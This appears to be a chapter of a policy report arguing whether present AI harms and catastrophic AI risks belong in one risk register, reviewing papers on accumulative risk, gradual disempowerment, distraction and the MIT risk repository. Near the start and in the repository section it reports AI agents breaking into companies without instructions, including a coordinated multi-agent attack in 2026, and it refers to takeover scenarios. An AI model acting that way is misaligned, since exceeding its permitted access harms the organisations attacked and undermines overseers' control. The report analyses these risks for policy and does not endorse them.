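1. Some AI harms of different kinds have a common cause.
2. Such harms happen together more often than their separate probabilities suggest, and removing the cause reduces all of them.
3. People who track the harms separately are likely to miss this.
4. So people should track AI harms together.

Events in 2026 support the first premise, at least for agents. Badly configured tests contributed to break-ins by models from Google and Anthropic. A general-purpose model can also be a common cause of failures, because one faulty update may reach a benefits agency, a bank and a hospital on the same day.

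The third premise is easier to dispute. The two officials could get the right answer without a shared list if each recorded the developer's security as a cause and asked the other to report any change. Many AI harms also have no important cause in common. For instance, the "all or nothing" repayment rule that ruined Dutch families had nothing to do with whether anyone could steal a model.

Even a real common cause may be too weak to matter. If the security failure raised the chance of each harm only from 1 percent to 5 percent, the chance of both would be 0.034 percent, compared with 0.020 percent if the harms were independent. A register with 100 entries has 4,950 possible pairs, too many to investigate them all.

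But officials can only cross-reference a connection that someone has noticed, and someone usually has to read both lists to notice it. A reasonable compromise is to give each major cause its own entry, with links to the harms it affects, and to let at least one person see all the entries. Different officials could still monitor the hospital and the AI developer.

### Small harms that add up

Harms can also cause one another. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh uses this to question the usual division between the social harms of current AI and the existential risks of future AI. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways in which AI could bring about an existential catastrophe:

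- **Decisive risk** is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking control, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.
- **Accumulative risk** is the possibility that many less severe disruptions gradually weaken society until some shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

She compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage. If AI risk can work this way, there is a further argument for a shared register:

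1. Current AI harms can weaken the institutions that people rely on in a crisis.
2. Weaker institutions make it more likely that a later shock becomes a catastrophe.
3. Anyone who tracks the risk of catastrophe should also track what makes it more likely.
4. So people should track current AI harms and catastrophic AI risks together.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2035, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER" after the risks it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and trust erosion, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Fake videos have become almost impossible to recognise, constant surveillance has made people distrust institutions, and AI-designed financial products have made markets fragile. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots begin. People who no longer trust the news or the government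 can't coordinate a recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

No single system in the story has to be superintelligent or seek power, but the story shows only that such a sequence is conceivable. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread quickly, but a much weaker reason to think that people could never rebuild, which is what would make the collapse existential. She accepts that the hypothesis needs more support and suggests testing it with computer simulations.

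#### From a social media feed to a pandemic

A more modest version of the argument is that AI harms could contribute to a collapse even if they don't cause one by themselves. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's concept of an existential risk factor, which is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, even if it would not be a catastrophe itself. War between great powers is the standard example, because it could lead countries to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones.

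They describe several ways current AI could be such a factor. For example, an AI arms race could increase tension between nuclear powers or cause developers to neglect safety. They also trace a path from social media to pandemics, with links specific enough to test.

| Link | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| 1. AI systems that choose posts to hold people's attention spread more false claims about a disease | People see just as many false claims when AI does not choose their posts |
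| 2. These claims make people less willing to follow health advice or accept a vaccine | People whom researchers randomly assign to see fewer false claims behave no differently |
| 3. Their refusal makes an outbreak much worse | Similar places with very different refusal rates have similar numbers of deaths |
| 4. A worse outbreak makes an existential catastrophe more likely | Societies recover from severe epidemics equally well whether the response was good or bad |

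False claims about COVID-19 and its vaccines spread widely on social media, which is consistent with the first link but does not show how much AI selection of content added to the spread. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give some support to the second, since inaccurate claims in political conversations with AI were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The effects on people's views mostly faded within months, but someone could refuse a vaccine before then. However, the conversations in the experiments did not concern health and were very different from a social media feed.

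The fourth link has the least evidence. COVID-19 killed millions of people without coming close to ending civilisation, and nobody has observed a pandemic that did. The extra risk from this path is roughly

chance of an extreme pandemic × increase in the chance of permanent collapse because of distrust × share of that increase due to AI.

Suppose that an extreme pandemic has a 5 percent chance of happening this century, that distrust raises the chance that it causes permanent collapse from 2 to 3 percent, and that AI is responsible for a fifth of the increase. AI then adds a one in 10,000 risk of permanent collapse. If distrust raises the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the added risk is one in a million. These figures are invented, and anyone using the argument to set a budget would have to defend real ones.

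Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are similarly cautious about their map of causes, which connects tension between countries to five of its six sources of existential risk and AI surveillance of citizens to only one. They tentatively conclude that relations between countries deserve particular attention, but they call such comparisons speculative because one strong connection could matter more than five weak ones.

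#### Losing influence without a final shock

In both of these accounts, an event eventually turns accumulated harm into a disaster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that needs no such event. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, people could slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and governments. Voting and consumer choice would give them less control. They would also lose the less visible influence they have because these systems need people to function.

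A government that depends on its workers' taxes has a reason to keep those workers healthy and educated. Suppose taxes on wages provide 60 percent of its revenue, and AI replaces workers until that share falls to 10 percent. People can still vote, but a general strike would hardly affect the budget. The government might then listen more to the companies that own the AI systems, and those companies might ask for rules that let them replace more workers.

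This case fits badly into a register with separate lists for application, leverage and agentic risk. It starts with ordinary uses of AI, each of which may be lawful and profitable. Some people gain power, but they may not intend any harm. It could end with people unable to direct the systems they depend on, even if no AI agent ever disobeys an instruction. If a different official kept each list, the case could go untracked because each could reasonably leave it to the other two.

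The main objection is that people would notice and resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that worsens the harm but leave out feedback that limits it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on AI use. Countries also differ. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government has tighter control over how companies deploy AI. Jedlička therefore thinks a single worldwide decline is unlikely.

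The missing feedback matters because resistance can slow or even reverse a harm's growth. A harm that grows by 10 percent a year doubles in just over seven years. If resistance cuts the growth rate by 4 percentage points, doubling takes about 12 years, and if it cuts the rate by 12 points, the harm shrinks by 2 percent a year. Whether current harms build up to a catastrophe depends on whether growth or resistance is stronger, and nobody has measured either.

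The criticism goes slightly too far. As Jedlička acknowledges, Kulveit's group considers a revolt but expects security forces equipped with AI to suppress it. Kasirzadeh also asks when corrective feedback would become too weak. Resistance isn't always effective either, and the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Resistance could also do harm. Jedlička thinks some of the most consequential disruptions may come from how people react to the expected arrival of advanced AI, as well as from the technology itself.

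The Dutch childcare-benefits affair gives some support to both sides. Courts, regulators and two parliamentary inquiries eventually responded, which is the kind of correction Jedlička expects, but by then the tax authority had used its strict repayment rule for about a decade. A register could track how long it takes to stop an AI harm after the first credible report. If that time falls as AI use grows, that would be evidence against the accumulation argument, and if it rises, that would be evidence for it.

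Even if harms accumulate, the same people don't have to manage all of them. Kasirzadeh recommends strict central control for decisive risks, perhaps through a treaty like the one on nuclear weapons, and a network of local and regional bodies for accumulative ones. To connect the two, she proposes a regularly updated checklist where developers and researchers would record how their projects contribute to AI risk.

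### Policies that need no agreement on reasons

People who disagree about which AI risks matter most may still want the same law. In *Bridging the Gap*, the AI policy researchers Stix and Maas (2021) suggest that such people use an idea from constitutional law, the **incompletely theorized agreement**, in which people agree on what to do without resolving their deeper disagreement about why. This is useful when they need to act soon and are unlikely to settle the underlying dispute in time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a famous example, because countries with very different philosophies accepted the same list of rights.

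Applied to AI, the argument is:

1. People who focus on current AI and people who focus on future AI have disagreements that they cannot settle soon.
2. Some policies would reduce risks that matter to each group.
3. Experts have more influence on policy when they act together.
4. So the two groups should cooperate on those policies without waiting to settle their disagreements.

Stix and Maas support the third premise with three historical cases. In 2003, a public quarrel between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left the public with a caricature of their field. By contrast, biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on standards for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Scientists who opposed anti-missile systems also stayed united on concrete goals, and helped prepare the way for a 1972 arms control treaty between the United States and the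 Soviet Union. These cases make the premise plausible, but three selected examples cannot show how much unity contributed. The two governments also had their own reasons to sign a treaty.

Stix and Maas suggest restricting hidden systems that shape what people see and believe. Someone concerned about current AI might support this to protect privacy and stop manipulation. Someone concerned about the distant future might fear that one generation could use such technology to make its own values permanent. Both could support a law requiring companies to disclose how these systems work and let independent auditors inspect them. Stix and Maas also suggest cooperation on military AI, disinformation and norms for publishing research that others could misuse.

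A duty to report serious AI incidents could win support in a similar way. A lawyer for benefit claimants would learn about faulty decisions, a hospital would learn about new kinds of attack, and a researcher who fears loss of control would learn about agents that exceeded their instructions. They would not have to agree on how likely a catastrophe is.

People who worry about different AI risks stop agreeing when a policy reduces one risk by increasing another. Suppose a government proposes to ban the release of the most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download. People who fear AI-assisted attacks may support the ban because a developer cannot withdraw a model that criminals have already copied. But those who fear that a few companies will control AI may oppose it because open models let others compete with those companies. Both groups could sign a statement that developers should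 release models "responsibly", but they would disagree again when a company wanted to release one of these models.

Stix and Maas warn that such vague statements can hide a disagreement without producing any policy. They prefer concrete agreements, such as one on a certification scheme with named safety tests. They also warn that these agreements can be brittle, because nobody has worked out when the parties' different reasons for them will lead to disagreement. An incident-reporting law could run into this problem quite soon. If a regulator receives 1,000 reports a year and has staff to investigate only 50, the lawyer, the hospital and the researcher will each want it to choose different reports.

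Stix and Maas's case for cooperation also has a more basic weakness as an argument for a single register, because it would still hold if everyone tracked risks separately. Three organisations with separate lists can support the same law. Stix and Maas say explicitly that the groups need not merge, and they regard diversity within a scientific community as generally good.

Some policies affect several risks, which is a reason to record remedies in one place. An entry for the incident-reporting law could list every harm the law should reduce, so that the person responsible for each risk would know whom to consult before anyone changed it. An entry for the ban on open-weight models would show that the ban lowers the risk of attack but raises the risk of concentrated power. Officials could then debate how much weight to give each effect before choosing a policy.

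## The case for tracking them separately

Gary Marcus signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, although he did not believe that AGI was near. His article *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* explains that much of the literature equated the two risks, but a system doesn't have to be superintelligent to cause serious problems. His immediate worry was "mediocre AI", unreliable systems that many people use and that have growing access to the outside world. He thought power often mattered more than intelligence, since one foolish person with the nuclear codes could destroy the world.

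Marcus's near-term category combines application risk, which comes from software making mistakes, with leverage risk, which comes from criminals and terrorists using software. The agents that broke into companies in 2026 fit neither side of his distinction well. They acted without instructions, which people in 2023 mostly associated with AGI, but few people call them AGI. His point about access has held up better, because Gemini could not have entered three companies' systems if its testers had kept it off the internet.

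Marcus called the choice between the two "not an either/or situation" and thought that ranking the risks was a red herring, because doctors still treat sepsis even though cancer kills more people. In June 2023 he told AFP that he was not very concerned about extinction, "at least for now", as Jammot (2023) reported in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. So his distinction does not by itself show that anyone should track the risks separately. The arguments for doing so concern the evidence for each risk, the effect of ranking them together, conflicting remedies, and limited attention.

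### Frequencies and arguments

If auditors recheck 1,000 of the Nevada tool's draft rulings and find 100 faulty, the true error rate is probably between 8 and 12 percent. They can repeat the check next year to see whether the tool has improved. Nobody can estimate the risk of a permanent loss of control over AI this way, because it has never happened. The evidence about that risk consists of arguments such as Carlsmith's, tests of what models can do, and a small number of incidents.

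In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe two sound ways to estimate a probability. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from data on millions of similar drivers, and a poker player can calculate the chance of a flush from the rules and the number of cards. Catastrophic AI risk has neither similar past events nor a precise model, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. In another essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe such numbers as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification".

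A clean record doesn't help much either. Suppose general agents had been in wide use for five years without any catastrophe. The highest yearly chance of catastrophe that this record could not rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, would be

1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45, or 45 percent.

A risk register that listed both faulty rulings and loss of control at "10 percent" would mislead readers, because the first figure would be a measurement and the second a guess. Different people also need to update the two entries. An auditor can revise the first after each sample of rulings, but the second should change when a new model does something unexpected or someone finds a flaw in an argument behind the estimate.

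Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replies that the difference is one of degree. His example in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

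No one could tell from the flight record who was right. Shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but there was a 79 percent chance of that even if the engineers were correct that each flight carried a 1 percent risk (0.99²⁴). The useful evidence came from people who understood the mechanism. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the seals on the booster rockets, knew that cold weather could make the seals fail. They argued for hours against the launch, but their managers overruled them.

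The example shows that people sometimes have to act on an argument about how something could fail. It is less helpful for deciding which argument about AI to trust. As Price acknowledges, the Thiokol engineers' expertise was exceptionally clear because they had designed the part in question, while nobody has designed an AGI. Leading AI researchers also disagree about the danger.

The evidence for present harms is also poorer than the Nevada example suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database collects its cases from news reports, so it reflects what journalists find newsworthy. They also think researchers know very little about how attackers use AI. Some application risks, such as a nuclear launch after a false alarm from an AI warning system, have never occurred, so they have no measured rate. A register divided by kind of risk would therefore still mix measurements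 with guesses. It would be more accurate to record, for each entry, whether the figure comes from a measured rate, a test, an incident or an argument.

### One ranking for everything

A single list encourages people to rank risks by size, even if the evidence for each is labelled. Suppose faulty AI systems are certain to kill 1,000 people a year, and there is also a small chance each year that AI kills a billion. The table compares these two risks by expected deaths.

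| Yearly chance of a billion deaths | Expected deaths a year | Compared with the certain 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 times as many |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | The same |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | One-tenth as many |

At 1 in 10,000, the catastrophe dominates the list. Making it a hundred times less likely produces a tie, and making it ten times less likely again reverses the order. The order changes at

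1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 in a million a year.

Nobody can tell whether the true chance is above or below that line. Better information about the certain deaths would hardly help. If there were only 500 a year, the line would move by a factor of two, to 1 in 2 million, and forecasters' estimates differ by much more than that. If an official used this ranking to divide a budget, the split would depend almost entirely on the least reliable number in the register.

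The problem is worse if someone treats extinction as infinitely bad, for instance because it would prevent all future lives. Any probability above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, which outweighs any finite one. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. They point out that people don't ordinarily set priorities this way. An asteroid impact could end civilisation, but governments spend relatively little on preventing one.

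Price accepts that nobody knows the probabilities precisely, but argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests the slogan "big bang, low bar" and wants it to become as familiar as "correlation is not causation". Emergency room doctors already follow this principle when they treat many false alarms as possible heart attacks, because missing a real one is much worse.

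On this view, someone who wants to dismiss a catastrophic risk needs to be extremely sure. Suppose a sceptic is 99 percent confident that AI cannot kill a billion people, but accepts that if this is wrong, the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year. The sceptic's overall estimate should then be at least

0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000 a year,

which means 10,000 expected deaths, ten times the certain loss. Marcus reasons in a similar way about his belief that language models are improving more slowly. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he writes that even a 5 percent chance that he is wrong would be a reason to prepare immediately.

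One objection is that anyone could demand precautions against anything by describing a bad enough outcome. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which a stranger gets a man's wallet by promising him an enormous reward that he cannot quite rule out. Price admits the objection is reasonable and says people have to rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm. But he doesn't think it applies to AI, because experts' probability estimates are far from tiny. Carlsmith's estimate, for example, was more than 10 percent by 2070. This answer works only for readers who give expert estimates some weight, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn against doing that.

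Price's principle also needs a unit for measuring risk. He takes the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. But AI has no equivalent of a flight. If the limit applies to each year, it allows 100 expected deaths a year from a catastrophe that would kill a billion people. If it applies to each new model, and companies release 100 a year, it allows 10,000. The certain loss of 1,000 lives is greater than the first figure and smaller than the second.

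Price argues well against leaving catastrophic risks off a register, but his argument doesn't justify ranking them against everything else. A separate list of catastrophic risks could have the low bar for entry he recommends without pushing the 1,000 certain deaths to the bottom of a longer list. However, Price wants the same community to work on short-term and long-term risks, partly to avoid inefficient specialisation, and officials would still have to compare the risks whenever the same money could go to either list. Separate lists can still stop an official from accidentally settling that comparison with a guess entered in a spreadsheet.

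### When a remedy for one risk worsens another

A ranking also assumes that reducing the risk at the top does no harm further down. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some defences against superintelligence would make ordinary AI risks worse. They are mainly concerned with "nonproliferation", which means limiting how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI. Governments could do this by requiring licences to build it, restricting exports of the necessary chips or banning open-weight models. The argument has four steps:

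1. If the main danger is a superintelligent system, it makes sense to keep powerful AI in a few hands that governments can watch.
2. If the main danger is people and organisations using AI for their own ends, society is safer when power is spread out and many people can use AI for defence.
3. Nonproliferation concentrates power and makes society depend on a few companies' models.
4. So it may reduce the first danger but increases the second.

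The third step partly concerns shared flaws. In the 2000s, computer worms could spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI, and each AI model has a 5 percent chance a year of a flaw that forces its users to shut it down.

| | All hospitals use one model | Ten models with 100 hospitals each |
|---|---|---|
| Average shutdowns a year | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that at least one hospital shuts down its AI | 5% | 40% |
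| Chance that all 1,000 do | 5% | About 1 in 10 trillion |

If the models' flaws are independent, having ten models makes small failures more common but a national failure almost impossible. The flaws might not be independent, since developers use similar methods and data. A single company with strict oversight might also build a safer model than ten companies in a hurry, in which case the 5 percent figure would be too high for that company's model.

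Concentration has other drawbacks in this account. Only researchers at the few permitted companies would have the deep access that much safety research needs. If someone stole a model or found a much cheaper way to train one, a society that had relied on keeping AI scarce would have few other defences. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer **resilience**, which means preparing so that shocks do less damage. Against AI-assisted biological attacks, for example, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, which would also stop attackers who had never used AI.

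The argument for restricting access while the risks are uncertain is equally serious. A government can correct the mistake of restricting too much, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so they may learn of a dangerous ability too late. Relying on resilience also works only if society survives the first shock and can learn from it, which it may not if the shock is an engineered pandemic or an AI system that people cannot stop.

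The journalist Derek Thompson makes part of this case. He accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will affect jobs slowly, but thinks its unpredictable new abilities make it unlike earlier technologies and justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons. They expect open-weight models to match the leading ones within months, so governments would need ever stricter controls to keep dangerous abilities scarce.

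They also doubt that such controls would be easy to lift. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action ended these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The case partly supports both sides, because the government corrected its mistake, but only after a long fight.

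A delay of a few months may still be worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They also call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. If it doesn't improve, the practical alternative to a restriction may be no defence. The dispute then depends on how much time a restriction provides and whether anyone would use that time to repair hospitals' computers and screen DNA orders.

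Most policies don't involve this conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor divide proposals for resilience into four groups and expect three of them to help however AI develops. These include protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. Only the fourth group, which includes promoting open models and having several competing regulators, might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing this group cautiously and being ready to change course. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, adds that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

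When remedies for two risks conflict, it helps to have a different official responsible for each risk. A ban on open models, for example, might reduce the risk of losing control of AI but increase market concentration. An official responsible for both risks might quietly favour whichever seemed more urgent, whereas two officials would have to argue about the ban in front of someone else, provided each heard about the other's proposals.

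There is also a political reason to keep the justifications apart. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They report that California's AI safety bill united its opponents, and that many of the scholars among them objected because its justification persuaded only those who already accepted its assumptions. People can support a law on wrongful benefit decisions without believing in superintelligence. If a government put both subjects in one bill, people who rejected the argument about superintelligence might also vote against protections for benefit claimants.

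### The distraction argument

Another objection is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. Richards and colleagues describe how this could happen. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and academics can study only so many problems. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so public attention tends to concentrate on one issue. Rules designed for a future superintelligence may then fit present problems badly. Richards and colleagues object to making existential risk from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they don't want research on it to stop.

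Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from newspapers, blogs and interviews:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate debates on policy while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies focus public discussion on future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI when they propose laws.
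2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms AI causes today.
3. So talk of existential risk distracts from dealing with those harms.

For each effect in the first premise, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Claimed effect | Swoboda and colleagues' assessment |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
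| Executives dominate the debate | They are prominent, but so are academics and others, and executives were powerful in policy debates long before |
| Companies focus discussion on future risks | There is little evidence of this, and Google publicly called biased images from Gemini unacceptable |
| Politicians focus on future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

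They also dispute the second premise, because attention to one danger of a technology can increase attention to its other dangers. But they accept that some distraction is possible. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend time cleaning the training data, while one worried about extinction might think this useless. They find the argument largely unsupported.

That verdict is fair to the argument as Swoboda and colleagues state it, but critics may not need the whole argument. Any one of the four effects could cause distraction by itself if it were real and strong enough, and Swoboda and colleagues agree that executives who push for self-regulation could have this effect. They deny only that talk of existential risk gives executives their power. Their evidence also consists largely of individual cases. The governor's veto shows that a bill on catastrophic risk can fail, but legislators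 had already spent time on it. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, so readers may want to see the same conclusion from people with less of a stake in it.

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found no sign that concern about present harms had fallen as talk of extinction spread. Google searches for AI ethics and related harms grew or held steady, and organisations working on these issues continued to receive funding. The US president's executive order on AI that year also covered bias, fraud and job losses. The UK's AI Safety Summit did emphasise existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues compare this emphasis to climate summits discussing global warming instead of local air pollution.

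These trends are evidence against a large and immediate collapse of interest in present harms, but they cannot show how much interest there would have been without talk of extinction. ChatGPT made people more interested in almost everything about AI. Suppose newspapers published 200 articles on AI in one year, 100 of them about present harms, and 400 the next year, 120 of them about present harms. Coverage of present harms would have grown by 20 percent while its share fell from 50 to 30 percent. Talk of extinction would have displaced some of that coverage only if newspapers would otherwise have published more than 120 articles on present harms in the second year.

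### Experiments on public concern

An experiment can provide the missing comparison by showing extinction stories to some people and not to others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, conducted online between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and the United Kingdom.

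Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style. Afterwards, participants in the first study rated how capable AI was of causing various dangers. Those in the second rated how likely the dangers were and how large their impact would be, and those in the third rated all three.

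The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed average ratings.

| Rating | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only fall in the last three rows is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, whereas all three rows should show falls if extinction stories distracted people. That drop narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger third study. The increase of 0.18 in the first study was clearly significant, which suggests that frightening stories about AI may make people more worried about it in general.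 In the third study, participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

The paper's title somewhat overstates these results. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with months of news coverage. More importantly, participants could rate every danger 10 out of 10, so the ratings did not measure how they would divide limited time, such as when choosing which public meeting to attend on their one free evening.

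*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) used a different method, which forced people to choose between messages about AI. It tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest.

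So a message about jobs will probably get more people to sign a petition or write to their representative than one about extinction. This makes it less plausible that extinction is crowding out public concern about other AI risks. But the researchers did not test whether hearing about extinction made people less willing to act on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues also work for campaigning and policy organisations. They take extinction seriously and hope that concern about everyday harms will build support for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks, which is almost the reverse of the distraction critics fear.

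### Public worry and official agendas

The participants in these studies did not have to divide a limited budget, as regulators do. A person can worry about biased software and human extinction at the same time, but a regulator with enough staff for 50 investigations a year cannot open another without dropping one. If ministers tell the regulator to examine dangerous capabilities but give it no extra staff, it may investigate discrimination less, even if the public is just as concerned about it as before.

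Public opinion may have particularly little influence on these decisions. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people rank AI low when they compare it with problems such as war and unemployment. They also cite research finding that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions mostly determine policy. In that case, the attention of ministers, grant-makers and heads of research institutes matters most, and we can learn little about it from a survey of the general public. Some institutions have narrowed their remits to exclude certain present harms, and experiments with headlines could not have detected that change.

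*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a UK House of Lords committee called fears that AI threatens human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract from more immediate issues, though the committee could not rule out catastrophic risks. The paper also criticises the debate for neglecting harms in poorer countries. These harms would be hard to see in British or American surveys, which don't sample the people affected.

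Better evidence would come from comparing institutions. Suppose two similar regulators each investigate 40 cases of AI discrimination a year, and only one receives a new duty to watch for catastrophic risks. Two years later, that regulator investigates 44 cases a year and the other investigates 56. The comparison suggests that the new duty displaced about 12 cases, even though the first regulator's total rose. Researchers would need many such pairs, since two regulators can differ for other reasons. They could use the same method to check whether scandals over present harms take staff away from testing dangerous agents. For both kinds of study, regulators would have to record staff time separately for each kind of risk.

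## How registers, laws and surveys sort AI risks

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found 74 documents that each sort AI risks differently, and combined these classifications into one database. European law sets some duties for particular uses of AI and others for powerful general-purpose models. California has a separate law for the largest dangers, and the UK has a separate institute for them. These choices affect which harms a company must report and which harms nobody is responsible for.

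### A catalogue of 1,725 risks

For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) started from 17,288 search results, added documents that experts recommended, and kept 74 that classify AI risks broadly. They extracted 1,725 risks from these, though many overlap because different authors describe the same danger in different words.

The repository classifies each risk by cause and by domain. The causal classification covers whether a person or an AI system brings the risk about, whether this is intentional, and whether it happens before or after release. A risk counts as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so the label can apply to an AI system as well as a person. The seven domains are divided into 24 narrower categories.

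| Domain | Categories | Example | Usual kind of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | A biased decision on benefits | Application |
| Privacy and security | 2 | A model that leaks personal data | Application or leverage |
| Misinformation | 2 | False medical advice from a chatbot | Application |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | An AI-assisted cyberattack | Leverage |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Too much trust in a model's advice | Application |
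| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | A few companies gaining most of the power | Application or leverage |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | A model that pursues its own goals | Application or agentic |

The last column, which uses this report's terms, shows that the domains do not cleanly separate the three kinds of risk. The safety domain includes both software that fails in unfamiliar conditions and AI that seeks power. Someone who wanted only agentic risks could search for those that an AI system causes by pursuing a goal, but the results would depend on how much each original document explained. The researchers could classify only 1,480 of the 1,725 risks by cause.

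The repository is most useful for finding gaps in other lists. On average, the frameworks covered only 8 of the 24 categories. Just 7 percent of them included risks from several AI agents interacting, which became fairly prominent when hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together in an attack in July 2026. Of the risks in the repository, 13 percent arise before release and 62 percent after it, although the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased model.

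Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe any of the risks are, or how they affect one another, so the repository is a catalogue for building a risk register, not a finished register.

### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up survey, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to estimate the likelihood and severity of risks in the repository's 24 categories. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

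Experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. An expert who gave 15 points to "catastrophic" estimated a 15 percent chance of harm at that level.

The levels covered ten areas of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democratic norms |
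|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Severe injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

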